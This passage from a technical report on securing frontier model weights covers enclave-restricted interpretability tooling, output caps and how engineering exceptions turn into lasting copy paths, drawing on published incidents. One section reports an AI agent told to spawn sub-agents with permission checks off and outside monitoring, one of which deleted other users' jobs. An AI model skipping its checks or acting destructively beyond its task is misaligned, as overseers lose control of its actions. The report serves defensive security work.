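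Most altered copies are no longer useful once the developer has scored them. If a question comes up later, rerunning the attack may take less effort than keeping the copy secure. A rerun may give a different score, though, since Qi and colleagues got different outcomes from different seeds. For the few results that affect a release decision, the developer should keep the adapter, the seed and the order of the data until its reviewers finish.

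Deleting a file doesn't remove its backups, so the service can encrypt each altered copy with a separate key and destroy that key on the deletion date, which makes every backup unreadable. The same key should encrypt the optimizer's saved data, because a checkpoint that lets training resume also contains the altered weights.

The inventory has to include running models as well as files, because a tester may delete the checkpoint and forget that the model is still loaded on a server and available to query. Tinker, for example, has a command that saves the trained weights and immediately opens a connection for generating text from them. The service should close that connection when it destroys the key, and until then it should log every query and limit access to the people who designed the test.

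## Can interpretability research on parameters run inside a restricted interface?

Fine-tuning a model doesn't require looking at its weights, but some interpretability researchers study the weights directly to explain how a model produces its answers. Fixed programs can do most of the calculations, and the results are usually a few kilobytes. But some methods produce files that a thief could use as a copy of the model. Researchers also often can't decide what to calculate next until they see the last result, so waiting for approval of each new program slows them down a lot.

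### Activations and parameters

Most interpretability research examines activations, which change with every input. A researcher runs a large sample of text through the model, records the numbers that a layer computes, and trains a second network to rewrite them as combinations of a few "features". One feature might be active only on negations such as "not" and "never". This work requires a job that runs next to the model, as an evaluator's probe does.

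Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, point out that activation features show what a layer represents but not how its weights produce it. Explanations fitted to a sample of text may also fail on unfamiliar text. This matters for safety because a behavior that the sample never triggers may leave no trace in the activations, even though the weights behind it are the same for every input.

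### Splitting a matrix into simple pieces

The oldest tool for reading a weight matrix is singular value decomposition (SVD). It rewrites any matrix W as a sum of pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, the list v determines which inputs the piece responds to, the list u gives the direction of its output, and the singular value σ is its strength. Take a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4) and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2), so it stretches the first direction by 4 and the second by 2. Those are its singular values, and the two pieces are:

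| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Piece with strength 4 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Piece with strength 2 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Sum | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

The second piece contributes nothing for the input (1, 1), because 1 − 1 = 0. An engineer could delete that piece and the output would still be (4, 4).

The input to this calculation was four numbers. The singular values are two numbers, and they don't reveal the matrix, since the one with rows (4, 0) and (0, 2) has the same two. The full factorization is ten numbers (two strengths and four lists of two), and anyone who has them can rebuild the matrix exactly. The same comparison for one of Kimi K2's expert tensors, at 16 bits per number, looks like this:

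| What the program returns | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All singular values | 2,048 | 4 KB |
| The 10 strongest pieces | 92,170 | 184 KB |
| All 2,048 pieces | 18.9 million | 38 MB |
| The original tensor | 14.7 million | 29 MB |

SVD is a standard library routine, so a developer could certify it once and offer it as a mediated tool. The tool would need to limit the total number of pieces it returns per tensor across requests. Otherwise a researcher could ask for pieces 1 to 10, then 11 to 20, and so on, and have the whole tensor after 205 requests.

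### Bilinear layers

A single matrix explains only part of what a model does. Between matrix multiplications, most models apply a nonlinear function to each number, which makes it hard to trace an output back to the weights. Pearce and colleagues studied a kind of layer that leaves this function out:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Each output is therefore a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and a matrix of "interactions" can hold the strength of every pair. Suppose an output multiplies the first input by the second. Its interaction matrix has two eigenvectors, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output splits along them:

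x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only one input is on, the two terms are both ¼ and cancel. If both are on, the result is 1. The layer has learned to compute the logical AND of its inputs, and a researcher can read that from the weights without running the model.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. It combines a negation with a negative word and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. One large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66) stood out. They also worked on a published puzzle that asks researchers to find the secret rule behind an image classifier. Earlier solvers had needed the training images and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear version of the classifier and recovered the rule from its weights alone.

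The results on larger language models are less complete. In models of up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most of the tested features, with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. But those features first had to be extracted from activations. Most leading models use a different layer, SwiGLU, which performs slightly better, so a developer would have to change its model's architecture to use the method in full.

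For a bilinear layer as wide as Kimi K2's, with 7,168 inputs and outputs, the table of all interactions would have 368 billion entries, more than 8,000 times as many as the 44 million weights in one expert. A program in the weight enclave should therefore calculate the interactions for one output at a time and return only the strongest eigenvectors, at 14 KB each.

Exporting even short lists of eigenvectors may be risky. In the image classifiers, keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent. A layer is easy to explain when a few directions account for most of its output, but that also makes it easy to compress. Nobody has shown that a frontier language model would still perform well after such a cut, but a tool that exported the top eigenvectors of every layer could be exporting a small working model. Pearce and colleagues also note that their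 technique could help someone extract details of a model's training data.

### Decomposing a whole network

SVD's pieces must be at right angles to one another, but a model's mechanisms needn't be, and they can span several layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for components of the whole network at once. They trained the components to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to be needed as rarely as possible. If one component stored the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should change only the model's answers about the sky.

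Attribution-based parameter decomposition found the known mechanisms in three toy networks. It can't be used on large models, because every component is as large as the network. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, 10,000 components would take up 20 petabytes.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, cut the cost by building each matrix from small pieces like those in SVD, each of them a pair of lists. Unlike SVD, the method lets a matrix have more pieces than it has rows or columns. One part of the training loss measures how far the pieces are from adding up to the weights:

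loss = average of (W − Σ U_cV_cᵀ)²

The other parts test which pieces each input needs. A small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece, and the program multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole, and one with an importance of 0 may keep any fraction of its strength. Training rewards low importances but penalizes any change in the model's output. In the hand-worked example, the input (1, 1) needs only the piece with strength 4, while the input (1, 0) needs both. This method also worked only on toy networks.

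*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applies a third version to a real but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and decomposes about 28 million of them. Random values of r can miss damaging combinations, so the new version also searches for the values that change the output most. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces and used 9,972 of them. On average, the model needed 205 at each position in a text.

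They used the pieces to trace single predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Six pieces were enough to raise it to 0.895. One group of them carried the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other reacted to the verb "lost". But the probability fell below 0.0005 when the program partly restored the supposedly irrelevant pieces in the worst combination. A more robust account took 150 pieces, and even then the probability dropped to 0.443 under the same test, so the explanation is still incomplete. The decomposition is incomplete too. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 40.2 after 320 steps.

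The storage size of the pieces matters more for security. Each attention piece has 1,536 numbers and each feed-forward piece has 3,840, so the 9,972 pieces in use come to between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the 28 million weights they replace. With all its pieces in place, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original, which made it as good as the original was after 82 percent of its training. A decomposition of a frontier model could therefore be as useful to a thief as a copy of the weights, and the inventory of copies should include it.

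The graph that explains a prediction is much safer to export. If all 150 pieces were connected, the 11,175 connections would take 45 KB at 4 bytes each. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey stress that nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph without the model itself. They consider this a shortcoming of the explanation, but it is an advantage for security.

### Connections between features

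Other researchers learn features from activations and then use the weights to find out how the features affect each other, as Anthropic did in its 2025 circuit tracing work. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the cross-layer transcoders it uses, networks that replace a model's feed-forward layers and have sparse, readable features. Goodfire trained them on GPT-2 Small and tested them on an already understood mechanism that the model uses to judge whether one number is greater than another.

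Each feature has a list of numbers that it writes and a list that it reads. If one feature writes (2, 0, 1) and a later one reads (1, 3, 0), the strength of their direct connection is 2×1 + 0×3 + 1×0 = 2. This number doesn't depend on the text, although the connection matters only when the first feature is active. In attention layers, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey similarly calculate how strongly each query piece interacts with each key piece.

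An export tool could list a feature's 100 strongest connections in 800 bytes. It should accept only features already in an approved set, because a researcher who could have it multiply a weight matrix by any two vectors could extract one weight at a time, using vectors with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Exporting the complete table of connections along with the feature vectors is also unsafe, because someone with enough of both could solve for the weight matrix.

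### Models trained with few weights

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most of the weights forced to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). For each of a set of simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit (part of the network) that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that they had found the right part.

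A circuit in such a model consists of actual weights, but few of them. A thousand weights take up 8 KB, at 4 bytes for each value and 4 for its position. The sparse model is a separate model that may never be worth stealing, since it keeps only part of an ordinary model's language ability. That changes if a developer uses it to explain its frontier model. Gao and colleagues describe training a sparse model together with an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert between their activations, so that a mixture of layers from both still predicts text well. A sparse model that matches a frontier model this well is in effect its student and needs the same protection as any other student.

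Two 2026 papers extend this work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in a sparse model can each be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. The comparison models were small too, including Pythia-70m, a public model with about 70 million parameters. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* also looks for circuits, by decomposing weights into sparse parts. If the parts from any such method can be reassembled into the model's matrices, the full set is a copy of the model and must stay in the enclave.

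### Reads, code and results

| Method | What it reads | Is the code stable? | What researchers need back | The full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | One matrix at a time | Yes | Singular values and a few pieces, 4 to 200 KB | Larger than the matrix |
| Bilinear analysis | One layer, plus a feature to explain | Yes, once the features exist | A few eigenvectors, 14 KB each | Thousands of times larger than the layer |
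| Parameter decomposition | All the weights, plus activations and gradients on sample text | No, three versions in 16 months | A graph of about 150 pieces, up to 45 KB | About as large as the weights |
| Feature connections | The features' lists and the weights between them | The calculation is, but the training of features still changes | The strongest connections, under 1 KB per feature | Enough to solve for the weights |
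| Weight-sparse models | A separate model, sometimes trained alongside the original | No | A small circuit, a few KB | A working model |

Every program in the table can run where the weights are, and every result a researcher would normally read fits within RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour. The full results have to stay inside, because the SL5 draft's outbound cap assumes that outputs are much smaller than the model. Small results still carry some information, since a list of 2,048 singular values for each matrix reveals one of the matrix's dimensions. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells secure AI hosting, writes that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive.

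### The case for unplanned queries

Researchers can object that the table covers only finished methods. A lot of their work is asking a question, seeing something odd, and asking a follow-up question they hadn't planned.

In the 2026 decomposition, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey gave the model a text that opens an angle bracket and then lists two letters separated by a comma, and studied how it predicts the closing bracket after the second letter. None of the pieces involved seemed to depend on the comma, so they wondered whether the model would also close the bracket after the first letter. It would, though with a probability of 0.119 instead of 0.547. They had to see the first result to think of the second question. If every new script waited 24 hours for approval, thirty such steps would take a month.

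Automatic summaries don't replace reading examples. The team used a language model to write a short label for each piece, but the labels missed important details. The researchers had to read examples to notice that two pieces tended to be active near the start of a text, whatever it was about.

The code is often rough, too. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports destroying the same small model's ability to predict German by adjusting one number, the strength of a single piece. The post describes its code as "really basic stuff an agent hacked together". That is reasonable for an afternoon's experiment on a public model, but in a weight enclave, where the SL5 draft allows only tested and signed code, reviewing the script could take longer than writing and running it.

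The draft proposes two defences against composition attacks, approved sequences and merged operations. Both also suit exploration badly, because a researcher who removes a different set of pieces after each result keeps changing the sequence. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such checks are feasible for interpretability.

### Developing methods on public models

Researchers can do the most experimental work on models that don't need guarding, as they have so far. The 67-million-parameter model takes up 134 MB at 16 bits, and the code for decomposing it is public. In a post about the work, *Interpreting language model parameters*, the team calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Researchers could test that claim on trillion-parameter open models such as Kimi K2, and find the bugs that appear only at scale, before running any code on a guarded model.

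Experiments on a public model can't answer questions about a particular frontier model, such as whether its training taught it to hide something. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey suggest decomposing only the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, to see what the training changed. A developer would want to do this with its own model, and the interesting findings would be the ones nobody expected.

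### A notebook with fixed commands

For that kind of work, a developer could keep the decomposition in the enclave and let researchers query it through a notebook with a fixed set of commands. One command could list the pieces the model uses on a prompt, another could weaken or remove chosen pieces and run the model again, and a third could show example texts for a piece. Reviewers would approve the commands once, and researchers could then combine them freely.

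Returning the ten most likely next tokens and their probabilities takes 80 bytes, so an output limit of 400 KB an hour would allow 5,000 such experiments an hour, and the bracket question would have taken only one. Output limits therefore barely slow this kind of exploration. Most of the delay comes from waiting for new code to be approved.

Some results are too large to export even as text. If the pieces for a trillion-parameter model together held as many numbers as its weights, and each were as long as a piece from a Kimi K2 expert, there would be about 109 million of them. At 50 bytes each, their labels would total 5.4 GB and take a year and a half to send at 400 KB an hour. Researchers would have to search the labels inside the enclave and export only the matches.

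So far, there is only weak evidence that editing a model requires free access to its weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey rewrote one piece of a model's weights by hand so that the model completed every emoticon as a surprised face. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and a hosted fine-tuning service could have trained it. The hand edit had fewer side effects across general text than an adapter trained on ten examples, so it may be useful where good training data is scarce. A restricted interface could support that edit too, by providing a fixed command for it.

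### Free code with a strict limit

Some research won't fit any list of commands, so the developer must choose between slow review and running unreviewed code. RAND's milder arrangement allows unreviewed code, with a cap on output as the main protection. A researcher who used the full 400 KB every hour of a 2,000-hour working year would take out 800 MB. Fifty researchers would take out 40 GB, which is 2 percent of the weights at 16 bits and 8 percent of a 4-bit copy. If all fifty colluded, they would need twelve and a half years to remove the 4-bit copy.

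This arithmetic holds only if the cap covers everything the researchers see. A remote desktop that streams video at 1 megabit per second sends 450 MB an hour, more than 1,100 times the limit, and a malicious program could draw weights on the screen as patterns of dots. So the notebook should send text and small charts instead of video of the screen. The machines should also have read-only access to the weights and no connection to the servers that train or run the model, because a cap on output doesn't stop unreviewed code from altering files.

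The SL5 draft rules out this arrangement in its enclaves. A developer that follows the draft would have to use the fixed commands for most questions and review new code for the rest. A few researchers who need to read the weights freely could instead work in RAND's isolated room. However, a decomposition made there is another full copy of the weights, which the developer has to record and eventually delete.

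## How do engineering exceptions become standing paths for copying weights?

Mediated tools and audited jobs can serve most engineering work, but eventually an engineer needs something they don't allow. The developer may then grant an exception that lets a person, program or machine bypass the restricted route to the weights. Most exceptions are reasonable when granted. They become dangerous when they outlast the problem they were meant to solve, because a thief can use a forgotten permission as easily as the engineer could.

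### From an urgent fault to a permanent copy

Suppose a training run on 10,000 accelerators stalls on a Friday evening, and the approved diagnostic tools can't explain why. At $2 per accelerator-hour, waiting 12 hours for a review would cost $240,000. The engineer on call asks for direct read access to the checkpoints, and two colleagues approve it. She finds the fault by midnight, and no one else has had raw access.

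She keeps the access over the weekend in case the fault returns. She has also saved her commands as a script that copies the latest checkpoint to a debugging cluster outside the weight enclave, where she can work without slowing the run. A 2 TB copy would take months under the cap on outbound data, so the script uses an exempt link, where the copy takes 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. On Monday the fault returns, and the script finds it in ten minutes and saves the run, so nobody wants to give the script up.

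The script uses the engineer's login, so it stops working when she goes on holiday. The team moves it to a service account, an identity for a program rather than a person. The script runs at three in the morning, when no one is available to approve its request, so the account gets permanent permission to read the weights. Anyone who can edit the script can now read the weights through it. If six engineers share the on-call duty, all six have raw access, and the access log shows only the account's name.

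Someone then changes the script to keep the last checkpoint it copied, which saves 27 minutes whenever an engineer needs it again. The debugging cluster now always holds a complete model. The original approval didn't cover a permanent copy, but the file looks like an ordinary cache, so nobody asks about it.

A few months later, an evaluation team finds it can load the model from the debugging cluster much faster than through the official route. It asks the training team rather than the security team for access, and another 24 people can now read the weights. The original fault has long been fixed and the engineer has changed jobs. Deleting the copy would break the evaluation team's tests, and nobody on that team knows why the copy exists.

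If each person has a 98 percent chance of not leaking the weights, as in Sella Nevo's illustration, the chance that nobody leaks them is 89 percent with six people and 55 percent with 30. No one at the company decided to give 30 people raw access. Each step had its own justification, but after the first night no step went through the process for approving access to the weights.

### How many exceptions stay open

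A simple rule from the study of queues, known as Little's law, gives the number of exceptions open at any time:

open exceptions = new exceptions per week × average lifetime in weeks

If a developer grants four exceptions a week and they last 13 weeks on average, about 52 are open at once. Cutting the average lifetime to one week would reduce that to about four.

The average can mislead, though. Suppose engineers close 19 of every 20 exceptions after a week, and the last one stays open for 241 weeks, more than four and a half years. The average is still 13 weeks. If a manager pushed everyone to close exceptions in half the time, the 19 might drop to half a week each, but about 50 exceptions would still be open.

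The number of open exceptions keeps growing if engineers leave some open forever. A developer that grants four a week will have granted 416 after two years. If it never closes 1 in 20, about 21 forgotten exceptions will remain open, in addition to about 49 others that staff have yet to close. The forgotten ones increase by about ten a year, however quickly staff close the rest, and reach 52 after five years.

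Suppose each open exception has a 1 in 10,000 chance per week of giving an attacker access to the weights. If 52 exceptions stay open all year, the chance that at least one does so is about 24 percent, compared with about 2 percent if four stay open. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the exceptions fail independently. They may not, because an attacker who found the service account in the example might find several others in the same place.

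### Exceptions that went unnoticed

AI companies don't seem to publish how many exceptions to their weight controls are open. The nearest thing is a list of unfinished work in Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, which includes reducing exceptions and bypasses, improving metrics on whether staff resolve them on time, and treating risks sooner after they appear. The list gives no numbers and doesn't specify whether any of the exceptions involved the weights. In a later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that errors in its security and other processes showed a standard of rigor "insufficient for more capable future models".

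The best-documented case concerns a different control, the classifiers Anthropic uses to check conversations and block help with biological weapons. These are separate models, and Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that they had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers.

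The cause was a flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the system kept no record of conversations the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was open, did not cover it because the company had not considered these platforms a source of risk.

Anthropic still had the transcripts and could search them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Anthropic also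 said the discovery made it more likely that other similar gaps exist.

The contractors could talk to the models but couldn't read their weights, so this was not a path for copying them. But it shows how long an exemption can last inside a company that looks for such problems, and how far one can reach even though a count of open exceptions would list it only once.

A few contractors also exploited a flaw in the same platforms to get an access key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic discovered this in April 2026 after an outside tip. The Next Web reports that the path had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and concluded that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

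A third incident in the same risk report is closer to the Friday-night example because it involved old instructions that nobody had revisited. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent's instructions were to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover this employee's use of AI or the new agents, and the damage alerted people after one of the new agents deleted many other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses AI on such clusters.

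Filters can also fail silently, with the same result. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of filters meant to keep some research transcripts out of its training data. Staff had misconfigured them, and they removed none of the transcripts for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

### Two cases at Microsoft

In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition software on GitHub with a link for downloading the models from Microsoft's cloud storage. In June 2023, the cloud security company Wiz found that the link gave access to the entire storage account. The account held 38 TB of data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also let people change files, so an attacker could have replaced the published models with tampered ones.

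The link was set to expire in October 2021, but when the date came, someone extended it to October 2051. Microsoft's security staff were unlikely to notice, because software on the user's own computer creates such links and the storage service keeps no list of them. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it and said no customer data had been exposed.

The second case involved a secret much smaller than a model. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft said in September 2023 that a system that signed credentials had crashed in April 2021, and that the resulting crash dump, a file containing part of the computer's memory, included the key. Staff had moved the file from an isolated network to a debugging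 environment on the ordinary company network, which was standard practice. The hackers later got into the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

In March 2024, Microsoft corrected this account because it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It still thought the most likely explanation was that a mistake had let the key out of the secure system and that the hackers had found it in the debugging environment. This is a hypothesis, so the case doesn't prove that a crash dump leaked the key.

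The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the theft, found better evidence of a temporary measure that became permanent. The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic process for replacing them and no alarm to warn staff about old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

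A key fits in a few kilobytes, so a cap on outbound data wouldn't have stopped this theft. Model weights are much larger, so they are harder to steal this way. But if a server crashes while running a model, the memory dump may contain part of the weights, and engineers will want to copy it to wherever their debugging tools are. A developer therefore has to keep crash files inside the enclave along with the checkpoints.

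### Limits of the evidence

These cases show that permissions granted as engineering exceptions can last for months or years, which makes the story of the debugging cluster plausible. They don't show how often that happens, and none is a known theft of model weights through such an exception.

Anthropic appears so often here partly because it publishes more than its competitors. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's disclosures are still incomplete. Its August report describes ten controls that protect the weights, and according to rud.is, the company redacted the caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six. Some of those caveats may be exceptions.

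Outside reviewers haven't filled the gap yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by METR staff, covers one section of the August report. The staff call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Someone checking exceptions would need to see the systems, because a written report won't include a flag that nobody knows about.

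### Expiry by default

The simplest remedy is to make every exception expire unless someone renews it. Anthropic's two-person approvals for access to the weights already expire this way. Service accounts need the same rule because the approval process for people doesn't cover them.

Expiry works only if renewing an exception is harder than letting it lapse. Suppose a developer grants four exceptions a week, and each ends after two weeks unless someone renews it for another two.

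| Share renewed at each deadline | Average lifetime | Open at once | Renewals per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 8 | 0 |
| 20% | 2.5 weeks | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 weeks | 16 | 4 |
| 90% | 20 weeks | 80 | 36 |

The last row has more open exceptions than the 52 in the earlier example, and a reviewer who gets 36 renewal requests a week is unlikely to read them carefully. A developer can prevent this by requiring a new approver and a longer explanation for each renewal, and by refusing to renew more than twice. The developer also needs to limit how long each exception can last, since the expiry period on Microsoft's storage link went from just over a year to 30 years.

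The end date has to apply to copies as well as permissions, because the checkpoint on the debugging cluster would otherwise remain after the engineer's access ended. Destroying its encryption key on the same date, as with altered models, would make the checkpoint unreadable, provided the approval had listed that copy.

Letting permissions expire can also break things. If the service account's permission ends at three in the morning during a long run, the engineers on duty will be angry and will probably ask for a permanent one. Microsoft stopped replacing its keys for much the same reason, after the replacement process caused an outage. The system should warn the owner a week ahead and let someone switch the permission off for ten minutes during working hours to see what fails. That test would also have revealed that the evaluation team depended on the copy.

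### Emergency access with alarms

Some faults can't wait for any approval, so many companies keep an emergency route that works immediately but alerts people. It is often called "break-glass" access, after the glass cover on a fire alarm. Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) recommends restricting it to the team responsible for the service, monitoring every use closely, and testing it regularly.

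For model weights, the emergency permission could allow reading but not export. The engineer in the example needed to run unapproved code on the checkpoint that night, which she could have done on a machine inside the enclave. The alarm would go to security staff outside her team, the system would record her commands, and her access would end after four hours. On Monday, someone would read the record and decide whether the new script should become an approved tool.

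Most importantly, a permission that switches off a block should never switch off the record. Anthropic already applied this principle to customers. Its May 2025 report describes exempting vetted organisations from some classifier actions while continuing to monitor them. The internal flag on the contractor platforms switched off both the block and the record, so nobody could see that the block was gone.

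If there are four emergencies a week, someone can properly investigate each of the 208 alarms they produce in a year. At 40 a week, security staff would learn to ignore the alarms. It is therefore worth tracking the number of emergency uses as well as investigating each one. A rise also usually means that the ordinary route is too slow.

### Counting the exceptions nobody recorded

A security team should know how many approved exceptions are open, who owns each one, and how old the oldest is. The worst exceptions are the ones missing from the list of approvals, so the team also has to compare that list with the permissions that the machines actually grant. It has to treat any permission without a matching approval as a possible break-in until someone explains it.

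Two separate searches can give an estimate of how many exceptions have not been found. Suppose one team reviews the permission settings and finds 40 exceptions, and another reviews the access logs and finds 30, of which 24 are also on the first list. The second team found 60 percent of the first team's exceptions. If it also found 60 percent of all exceptions, there are 50 in total, since 30 is 60 percent of 50. The two teams found 46 different exceptions between them, so about four are still missing. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some exceptions are hard for both teams to find, such as a flag that also disables logging.

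A developer can also test whether its controls work on every route. Once a week, it could send a harmless test message, which the classifiers should always block, through each platform. If this test had included the contractor platforms, it would have exposed the gap there in its first week. For the weights, a program could try to copy a 10 GB dummy file out of each machine that can read them. If the file arrives at full speed, the machine has a link that the cap doesn't cover. Anthropic's ASL-3 report also mentions decoys that alert staff when an intruder touches them. A fake checkpoint on the debugging cluster would show who was looking for weights there.

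### Replacing common exceptions with tools

Closing exceptions faster doesn't address the reasons engineers request them. If 40 percent of the 208 exceptions a year were for converting checkpoints, one approved conversion tool could eliminate the need for about 83 of them. If the average exception stayed open as long as before, the number open at once would fall from 52 to about 31. ByteDance's switch from conversion scripts to resharding at load time had a similar benefit.

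Google has taken this approach much further in a programme called Zero Touch Prod. Every change to production, the machines that run its live services, must come from an automatic system, pass a software check first, or go through an emergency route that Google audits. An engineer who wants to restart a set of servers sends the command to a program called a safe proxy, which checks whether the rules allow it, may ask a second person to approve it, records the request and then runs the command itself. Because the engineer never has permission to log in to the servers, a thief who steals her password can't use it to log in either.

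Google's book estimates that this approach could have prevented or limited about 13 percent of the outages the company evaluated. That is evidence that the restrictions can make services more reliable, although some engineers expect the opposite. But the figure is Google's own estimate, and it covers outages, not thefts. The proxy also becomes an attractive target because so many permissions run through it.

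Running a service is also easier to automate than research, because it uses the same commands every day. A developer could expect similar results for checkpoint conversion, quantization and most evaluation. Engineers investigating a new kind of training fault would still need the emergency route.

### Do strict rules drive engineers to workarounds?

Engineers often object that strict rules make security worse, because people under pressure find a way around them. If the official route takes 24 hours and using a colleague's saved copy takes ten minutes, many will use the copy. The unofficial route is more dangerous than an official exception because it has no owner, end date or record.

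Burdensome security rules can lead people to work around them. In 2017 the US agency NIST advised organisations to stop requiring scheduled password changes, partly because people tend to make small, predictable changes to the old password. Anthropic's leftover agent instructions fit the pattern too if whoever wrote them was tired of permission checks that interrupted the work, though the public accounts don't explain why the instructions existed.

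The effect could cancel out a tightening of the rules. Suppose the developer refuses half of all requests, so that two official exceptions begin each week and 26 are open at once. If engineers respond by creating one unofficial workaround a month, and each lasts two years because nobody knows to close it, 24 workarounds will be open as well. The total is 50, compared with 52 before, and the developer can see only the 26 official ones.

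The objection is stronger against rules that depend on people obeying them than against limits that machines enforce. An engineer who is angry about the delay still can't send 2 TB through a link that carries 1 megabit per second, and a hardware device at the edge of the enclave applies the same limits to everyone. Determined people can still get around such limits, for instance by photographing a screen, but only to take out kilobytes of data.

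A developer could therefore be strict about requests that would let a copy leave the enclave and still answer almost all others quickly. Reviewers could be on call at night, as training engineers are, and aim to answer urgent requests within half an hour. Even at $200 an hour, keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock would cost about $1.75 million a year, less than leaving a 10,000-accelerator run idle for four days. Keeping two reviewers on duty would cost less than eight idle days and would let the developer require two approvals.

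If a company punishes engineers who admit to a workaround, others will hide theirs, and the recorded number of open exceptions will fall while the real number rises. Treating each admission as a request for a missing tool shows the company where its official routes are too slow. It should reserve punishment for people who switch off logging or hide a copy after someone has asked about it.
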